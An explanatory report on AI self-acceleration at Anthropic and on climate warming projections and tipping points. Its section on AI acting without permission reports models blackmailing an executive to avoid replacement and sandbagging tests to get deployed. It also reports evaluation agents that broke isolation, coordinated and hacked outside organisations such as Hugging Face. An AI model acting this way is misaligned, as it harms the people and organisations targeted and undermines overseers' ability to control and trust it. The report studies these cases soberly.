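The fastest routes to superintelligence involve AI improving AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development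 in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

METR made a more independent attempt to measure the effect. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year."

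Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, an estimate METR stresses is very uncertain. Other methods give a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from Anthropic scaling up training compute faster. However, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs, a broader category than training compute.

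Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

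Even a well-established doubling in speed wouldn't show that the process can sustain itself. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that researchers take 12 months to build one generation of AI, and that each generation lets them work twice as fast on the next. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next takes six months, then three, and the whole infinite series takes 24 months. But if the research needed also doubles each time, every generation still takes 12 months. METR's estimate suggests that AI's help more than offset the rising difficulty for about a year, but it doesn't show whether that will continue.

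METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the coming 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

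A smaller METR experiment gives some idea of what AI could do without human help earlier in the year. METR had six models work on speeding up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5% respectively. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The companies that made these two models have since released stronger ones, so the results are a poor guide to current AI, but they show that AI that can help with research may still be far from able to do it alone.

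The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the METR assessment much more pessimistically. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and notes that forecasters had underestimated the acceleration. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

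### What has AI done without permission?

Growing ability matters to the takeover argument mainly if the systems also act against their developers' wishes. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested how 16 models from several developers behaved in fictional companies. In the main experiment, a model controlled a company's email, and the messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

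The researchers varied the setup to find out what caused this. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction could by itself produce harmful behaviour. When they removed both, the models did not act harmfully. Telling a model not to blackmail anyone or endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers had built the scenario to leave few alternatives to blackmail, and they knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved like this, so their percentages don't estimate how often AI blackmails people. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The difference could mean that the model behaves well only when it suspects it is being watched, or that it treats an obviously staged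 scene differently. The first explanation is more worrying because it would make good test results less informative.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, worked with OpenAI on a September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, a model found a document stating that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50% in chemistry, and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

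The researchers then trained models to recall and reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in its smaller o4-mini. These large improvements are evidence that training can reduce this behaviour. But the trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, and the researchers can't determine how much from this study.

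In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

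METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings in August. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Other incidents were similar. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs,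 compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of this is evidence of a plan to seize power. The Hugging Face agents appear to have been seeking information about a test they were taking, and their developer had assigned them hacking tasks. A system planning a takeover would have reasons to hide and to keep what it gained, whereas these agents pursued an immediate task by means nobody had approved. METR's conclusion about motive relies partly on what the agents wrote, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. Still, the simpler explanation, that they were trying to complete the task, fits because developers reward success at tasks and had evidently not done enough to make the agents respect the limits on them.

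The incidents do support a weaker part of the argument. Agents with an ordinary goal gained unauthorized access because it helped them pursue that goal, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. Hundreds of them also cooperated, even though the system was designed to keep them apart. Carlsmith expected warning shots before any far more damaging failure, and these incidents fit that description. Whether they make catastrophe less likely depends on how developers respond.

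### Can the companies slow down?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Less than a week after that run began, it started releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. After the September incident, it suspended most training and tool use for its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, that model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi's *AI #197* called it the latest frontier model.

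Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it.

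METR measured Anthropic's pace while Amodei was writing and found that it had about doubled in a year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports this alongside the company's preparations for what might be the largest stock offering in history. Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a company that stopped alone would only change who was in front, so these two facts don't prove that Amodei was insincere. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will slow down.

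A government could solve that problem by binding everyone at once. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Trump has said that the United States won't slow down, which also makes it harder for China to do so. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

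Outside scrutiny has grown, but mostly on the companies' terms. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, in which a company can decide how much METR sees, with the much stricter independence required of bank examiners. Amodei wrote a second part to his essay setting out what legislation should contain, and OpenAI has proposed a technical measure that companies could use to compare their pace. These proposals would make a coordinated slowdown easier to organise and check, but nobody has yet agreed to one.

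The pauses show that a company can stop valuable work when a specific failure alarms it. But they lasted weeks, and a pause that short mainly helps with faults that engineers can find and fix quickly. Nobody knows how to verify the goals of a system more capable than its testers, and there is no reason to expect researchers to solve that problem between two product releases.

### When might general AI arrive?

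People disagree widely about how much time remains to solve the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. After METR's assessment, he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

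In July, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later median dates from its surveys, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates refer to different events. Kokotajlo's is the start of very rapid self-improvement in AI research, which could come before AI can do most other jobs. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel would have to agree that such a system existed. A single occupation that AI was slow to master could delay that date for years, even if AI was already dangerous in other ways.

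The 2050 estimate also assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%. However, the institute conducted the survey in April and May, before the July attack and METR's assessment, and has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

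## How hot could the Earth get, and could warming run away?

Climate projections for 2100 vary less than forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which differ by more than twenty years. On current policies, the two best-known trackers project 2.7 or 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, with a plausible range of about 1.5°C to about 4°C. Much of the argument about worse outcomes concerns "runaway" warming, a word people use for very different processes. Ordinary feedback amplifies any warming and is already happening. A true runaway greenhouse would boil the oceans, and physicists think people almost certainly can't cause one. Warming past some threshold could also push the planet a few degrees further even if emissions stopped, and this is harder to rule out.

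### The present trend

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, put 2025 at 1.43°C above the 1850–1900 average, give or take 0.13°C, in its *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026). The first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C above it, according to WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026). The final figure for 2026 will probably be higher, because a very strong El Niño is moving heat from the Pacific into the air. Because single years vary like this, scientists judge the 2015 Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit by averages over decades. That long-term average is now only years from crossing the limit. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports that in September the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) changed its assessment of staying below the limit from unlikely to impossible.

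Emissions have stopped growing quickly, but they haven't clearly started to fall. Human greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, according to UNEP's latest *Emissions Gap Report*, as cited in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked. For 2026, the Global Carbon Budget projects a 0.4% drop in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, to 38.2 billion tonnes. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) gives the margin of error as a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and quotes the project's coordinator attributing about half the drop to the war in Iran, which cut oil use. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) shows total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and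 peat fires, still rising from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

By UNEP's rule of thumb, every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. Each tonne adds about as much warming as the one before, over the range of warming that climate models usually cover. In a runaway, later tonnes would add increasingly more warming, and eventually the planet would keep heating even without further emissions.

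UNEP and Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that analyses governments' policies, published projections in autumn 2026. The tracker's figures here are from Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026).

| What governments do | UNEP, warming by 2100 | Climate Action Tracker, warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
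| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C, or 1.9°C if every announced target counts |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because UNEP usually quotes a level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker quotes a median. UNEP's median for current policies would therefore be lower than 2.8°C, and probably lower than the tracker's 2.7°C.

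In UNEP's most hopeful pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but existing pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%. The pathway also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently, and UNEP is unsure whether this is possible at that scale.

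### Why the projection fell from 4°C

In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reported that the world would warm by 3.7 to 4.8°C by 2100 without further efforts to cut emissions. A year later, Climate Action Tracker estimated that the policies then in force would lead to 3.6°C of warming. By November 2025 its estimate had fallen to 2.6°C. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) credits much of the fall to the Paris Agreement, which spurred national policies and investment in clean technology. Solar and wind are now the cheapest sources of power, and in 2025 renewables generated more electricity than coal for the first time. Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* reports that the UN Environment Programme's projections have also dropped by about 1°C since 2015.

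Part of the fall from 4°C to 2.6°C comes from a change in what researchers were projecting. The older figure assumed no new climate policy, and many such scenarios had coal use growing for the rest of the century. That growth now looks unlikely. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of its highest-emission scenarios was "considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector" (quoted in *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century*, 2024).

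Changes in method account for some of the rest. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to updated methods. Climate Action Tracker's estimate fell from 2.7°C to 2.6°C in the same year, largely because of a better treatment of China's emissions after about 2050, and a year later it was back at 2.7°C.

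Most of the real improvement happened before about 2020. Since then, according to Climate Action Tracker, the growth of clean energy and the continued expansion of fossil fuels have cancelled each other out. In 2025, UNEP projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C under countries' pledges, and in 2026 it raised the projection to 2.6°C. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* quotes report co-author Anne Olhoff, who attributes the increase to the formal withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions.

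Warming could be well above or below a central estimate of 2.7°C. Climate Action Tracker's 2025 estimate was 2.6°C, with a range of 2.1 to 3.3°C. According to Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), UNEP's experts see a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which introduces a fast program that imitates full climate models, gives a wider range of 1.5 to 4.0°C for 2081–2100 because it combines several policy and pledge scenarios, from the low end of the coolest to the high end of the warmest. By the same method, the scenarios in the IPCC's last assessment go up to 6.1°C, and the set that modellers are now adopting goes up to 4.2°C.

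Warming of 4°C has moved from the middle of the projections to near the edge. It could return to the middle if governments dropped their climate policies or if the climate proved more sensitive than most scientists think. Under current policies, warming would also continue after 2100, because emissions would not have reached zero. *The Climate Response to Five Trillion Tonnes of Carbon* (Tokarska et al., 2016) simulated burning roughly all the fossil fuel that people could plausibly extract. The simulated warming was 6.4 to 9.5°C, which gives some idea of how hot people could make the planet without runaway warming.

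### How feedback amplifies warming

If the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and only temperature could respond, the planet would warm by about 1.2°C. At that point, it would radiate enough extra heat to space to balance the heat that the added carbon dioxide trapped. In reality, warmer air also holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Ice and snow melt and expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too, and on balance they probably add to the warming.

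The standard formula for the result is:

warming = no-feedback warming / (1 − f)

Here f is the extra warming, in degrees, that feedbacks add for each degree of warming. If f is 0.6, the first 1.2°C causes another 0.72°C, which causes another 0.43°C, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total settles at 3°C even though every round causes more warming. If f is 0.75, the total settles at 4.8°C. The total grows without limit only if f reaches 1, because each round is then as large as the one before it.

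The 3°C in this example is also the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity. Its 2021 assessment gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. In the formula, the wider range corresponds to an f between 0.40 and 0.76. The IPCC also estimated the feedbacks separately. For each degree of warming, Earth would radiate about 3.2 extra watts per square metre if nothing else changed. Water vapour, with the related change in how temperature falls with height, reduces this by about 1.3 watts, clouds by about 0.4, and melting ice and snow by about 0.35. The feedbacks would have to grow by roughly half to cancel all 3.2 watts.

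The formula also explains why scientists find it easier to rule out very low sensitivities than very high ones. Raising f from 0.60 to 0.65 adds about 0.4°C to the warming from a doubling, but raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 adds 1.2°C. The same error in measuring f therefore changes the warming estimate much more when f is high. This gives the estimates a long upper tail, which strongly affects decisions about how much to spend on prevention.

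The IPCC hasn't revised its range since 2021, and its next full assessment is still in preparation. Individual researchers have argued for changes in both directions. James Hansen, the former NASA scientist who warned the US Congress about warming in 1988, estimated a sensitivity of 4.8°C with colleagues in *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023) and about 4.5°C in a follow-up in 2025. His case depends partly on how cold the last ice age was and how much warming air pollution has offset, and other scientists dispute his estimates of both. In *Last Glacial Maximum Pattern Effects Reduce Climate Sensitivity Estimates* (2024), Cooper and colleagues accounted for the unusual pattern of cooling caused by the huge northern ice sheets during the same ice age, and estimated a sensitivity of 2.9°C, with a likely range of 2.4 to 3.5°C.

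Newer evidence comes from Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it receives and the heat it gives off. National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026), citing the WMO, reports that the imbalance has grown by 0.3 watts per square metre per decade since 2001, compared with 0.13 since 1960. Myhre and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, found that climate models with low sensitivity have trouble reproducing the recent trend. That is a reason to doubt the bottom of the IPCC's range, but it gives less support to the top, because cleaner air also lets in more sunlight and scientists haven't settled how much of the trend this explains. Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025) quotes Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, as saying that the climate may be more sensitive than scientists had thought,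 which is still debated.

Sensitivity measures the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The concentration is now 53% above its 1750 level, which is about six-tenths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. At a sensitivity of 3°C, that would eventually bring about 1.8°C of warming if the concentration stayed at this level. But if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the concentration would fall, because oceans and plants would go on absorbing it. In 2020 MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models in which carbon dioxide emissions suddenly ceased. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29°C, with an average close to zero. This is the best evidence that cutting emissions can still limit warming.

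Most definitions of climate sensitivity leave out the feedback in which warming makes the land release more greenhouse gas. Ben Poulter of the nonprofit Spark Climate Solutions warned in September 2026 that permafrost, wetlands and wildfires threaten to "feed further warming" this way, Common Dreams reports. Permafrost is the best-known case because the frozen soils of the north contain more carbon than the atmosphere does. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that by 2100 permafrost would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon (range 3 to 41) as carbon dioxide for every degree of global warming. By UNEP's rule of thumb, 18 billion tonnes of carbon (66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) would add about 0.03°C, and even the top of the range would add less than 0.1°C. Methane and sudden collapses of thawing ground would increase these figures. The feedback makes climate targets harder to meet, but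 f is still far below 1.

### Could the oceans boil away?

The formula treats f as a constant, which is reasonable for a few degrees of warming but not for a hundred, because of water vapour. In today's climate a hotter surface sends more heat to space, which stabilises the temperature. But as the air gets hotter and wetter, it becomes opaque to almost all the heat from below. Heat then escapes only from a layer high in the atmosphere, and the physics of condensing water fixes that layer's temperature. If the surface gets hotter still, the layer rises but stays at about the same temperature, so the planet radiates no more heat than before.

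This ceiling on the heat a moist atmosphere can lose makes a runaway greenhouse possible. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that a planet absorbing more sunlight than the ceiling allows would keep heating until its surface reached about 1,400 kelvin (1,100°C), hot enough to glow at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. Venus probably went through this long ago, and they estimate that Earth will in around two billion years, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter.

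In *Low Simulated Radiation Limit for Runaway Greenhouse Climates*, Goldblatt and colleagues (2013) used detailed data on how water absorbs each wavelength to calculate a ceiling of 282 watts per square metre. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, leaving a margin of about 40. Doubling carbon dioxide initially traps about 4 watts per square metre, but this isn't directly comparable to the margin because carbon dioxide brings in no extra sunlight. It could cause a runaway only indirectly, by making the planet so hot and wet that it absorbed much more of the sunlight it already receives.

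According to the 2013 paper, a runaway is possible in principle. The researchers calculated that a steam atmosphere without clouds would absorb 294 watts of sunlight, more than the ceiling. If Earth somehow got into that state, today's Sun might be strong enough to keep it there. Earth is safe because large parts of its atmosphere are dry and let heat out, and because its clouds reflect more energy than they trap. The researchers thought human emissions were probably too small to start a runaway.

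Ramirez and colleagues (2014) revisited the earlier result in *Can Increased Atmospheric CO2 Levels Trigger a Runaway Greenhouse?* They understood it to mean that carbon dioxide might conceivably trigger a runaway at about 100 times today's level. Using similar data but a more consistent method, they found that no increase in carbon dioxide would cause one on the modern Earth. They still didn't get a runaway when they removed all the low clouds that cool the planet and added high clouds that warm it.

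All of these calculations treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. Three-dimensional models can represent the dry regions, and Leconte and colleagues found in 2013 that these regions make a runaway much harder to start. In their model, sunlight had to be about 10% stronger before one began. But in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and Solar Forcing*, Popp and colleagues (2016) found that raising carbon dioxide changed the clouds on their simulated planet and made its average sea-surface temperature jump above 57°C. The planet kept its oceans, at least at first, but hardly anything now alive could have survived in most places. The simulated planet had no continents, so the result isn't a forecast for Earth.

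The geological record provides evidence about runaway warming that doesn't depend on models of clouds. About 50 million years ago, carbon dioxide stood between 1,150 and 2,500 parts per million (ppm), and the planet was 10 to 18°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, according to the IPCC's 2021 assessment. Mammals flourished, and the warming did not run away. The Sun was only about half a percent dimmer then.

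A 2009 planning document for the IPCC's fifth assessment said that a Venus-like runaway had "virtually no chance of being induced by anthropogenic activities". The same year, Hansen wrote in his book *Storms of My Grandchildren* that burning all the coal, oil, gas, tar sands and tar shale would certainly cause one. He withdrew the claim in 2013 after further calculations, and said that Venus-like conditions were plausible only over billions of years. Goldblatt and Watson also consider a runaway very unlikely, but add that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly and can't completely rule out a jump to a much warmer state.

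### The Hothouse Earth hypothesis

Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018) proposed a much milder kind of self-sustaining warming in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*. They suggested that there might be a threshold at around 2°C of warming, beyond which thawing permafrost, dying forests and melting ice would trigger one another and lead to a "Hothouse Earth", perhaps 4 to 5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, with seas 10 to 60 metres higher. The change would take centuries or longer, and cutting emissions might not stop it. In terms of the formula, f would rise to 1 or more for a while and then drop back, so warming would sustain itself until the climate reached a new stable state.

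The paper's own estimates don't add up to that much warming. It estimates how much extra warming several carbon feedbacks would cause by 2100 if the world had otherwise warmed by 2°C. Weaker carbon absorption by land and sea adds 0.25°C, permafrost 0.09°C, and dying forests in the Amazon and the far north about 0.1°C together. With a small contribution from ocean bacteria, the total is 0.47°C, with a range of 0.24 to 0.66°C. This is a serious addition, equal to the warming from about 23 years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, but it only raises 2°C to about 2.5°C. The remaining two degrees or so depend on slower changes and on one tipping point triggering the next, which the paper describes plausibly but doesn't quantify.

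Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) have since estimated the chance of triggering each of 16 tipping points under policies like today's, and got an average of 62%. Adding the carbon that a dying Amazon and thawing permafrost would release raised the chances of further tipping only modestly, so by their estimate many tipping points could be triggered without causing a general cascade. Their result depends on thresholds that nobody knows well, and they considered only the effect of released carbon. Tipping points can also affect one another directly, for instance when meltwater from Greenland slows the circulation of the Atlantic.

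William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, is more worried. In the *2025 State of the Climate Report*, he and his colleagues wrote that a hothouse trajectory may have become more likely, because warming has accelerated and several feedbacks are growing. *The Risk of a Hothouse Earth Trajectory* (2026) sets out their case more fully. Their worry has some basis, because the 18 models in which warming stopped along with emissions mostly leave out ice sheets and sudden permafrost collapse, so they can't rule out slow warming over many centuries. But in the eight years since the hypothesis was proposed, no one has produced a model of the whole planet that warms from 2°C to 5°C on its own.

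### Where the tipping points may lie

*Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) reviews more than 200 studies and estimates the threshold for each tipping point. The table gives its central estimates for some of the most important ones, with ranges in brackets. The last column shows the effect on average global temperature once the change is complete.

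| What tips | Threshold | Time to complete | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs die off | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | 10 years | none estimated |
| Greenland ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years | +0.13°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years | +0.05°C |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years | +0.1 to +0.2°C |
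| Northern permafrost collapses | 4.0°C (3.0–6.0) | 50 years | +0.2 to +0.4°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation collapses | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years | −0.5°C |

Warming of 2.7°C would exceed the central estimates for the reefs and both ice sheets. It would be below the central estimates for the Amazon, the permafrost collapse and the Atlantic, but within or close to their ranges. Hare told *The Guardian* in 2025 that 2.6°C would probably trigger all of these except the permafrost collapse. His claim goes further than the 2022 estimates.

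The effects on temperature are small. At their upper ends, the warming entries in the table add up to about 0.8°C, spread over decades to ten thousand years. The review lists larger effects, about 0.6°C each, for the loss of Arctic winter sea ice and of most of East Antarctica's ice, but those losses would require more than 6°C of warming first. A tipping point can be a disaster without heating the planet much. For example, the complete loss of Greenland's ice would raise the sea by about seven metres.

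The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, written by about 160 scientists led by the University of Exeter, lowered several tipping thresholds. It put the Amazon's at 1.5 to 2°C when deforestation is counted along with warming, and warned that the Atlantic circulation could collapse below 2°C. It put the threshold for coral reefs at 1.2°C, which the world has already passed, and declared reefs the first major system to tip. Peter Mumby, a coral scientist at the University of Queensland, agreed that reefs are declining but pointed to evidence that some corals can adapt, and thought that well-managed reefs might last to 2°C.

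Other critics object to the whole approach. Kopp and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nature Climate Change* that the term "tipping point" lumps together very different processes, some abrupt and others taking millennia, and that it may encourage people to see climate change as a cliff edge when every tenth of a degree matters. The thresholds are also expert judgements based on scattered studies, which is why the range for the Atlantic circulation runs from 1.4 to 8°C. That range is too wide to treat as a forecast and mostly reflects how little is known about the threshold.

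### Will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. There the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south in the deep ocean. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt and make the water lighter, so less of it sinks. The current then brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. Past some point this loop could shut the circulation down.

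In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Two years later, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used past sea-surface temperatures to estimate that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times of Major Earth System Components from Historical Data*. When they allowed for gaps in the records and for different ways of measuring the circulation, the predicted date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

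Climate models also give conflicting results. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined runs that extend beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of high-emission runs, 37% of intermediate-emission runs, and 25% of low-emission runs. The low-emission figure is surprising, but few models have run that far, and they aren't a random sample of possible Earths. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic Overturning Circulation Even Under Extreme Climate Forcings*, subjected 34 models to sudden extreme warming or a flood of fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. The results differ partly because a circulation that has lost most of its strength counts as shut down in the first study but not in the second. Northern Europe would get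 colder whether the circulation stopped or only weakened that much.

Such a collapse is often the centrepiece of stories about runaway climate change, yet it would slightly cool the planet as a whole.

### The clouds at 1,200 ppm

One proposed tipping point, the breakup of stratocumulus clouds, would add a great deal of heat. These clouds form low, flat decks over about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical oceans and reflect a lot of sunlight. They last because their tops lose heat to the air above. The chilled air sinks and stirs the layer beneath, which brings up moisture from the sea and replenishes the cloud. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead make it harder for the cloud tops to lose heat, which weakens the stirring.

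Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes far too large to show how stratocumulus decks break up. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel instead simulated one small patch of cloud in fine detail in *Possible Climate Transitions from Breakup of Stratocumulus Decks Under Greenhouse Warming* (2019). When carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 ppm, the deck broke up into scattered clouds. They estimated that the lost shade would warm the planet by about 8°C, on top of the warming from the carbon dioxide itself. The deck re-formed only after the concentration had fallen well below 1,200 ppm. This is the closest result in the literature to a rapid and lasting shift to a hothouse climate.

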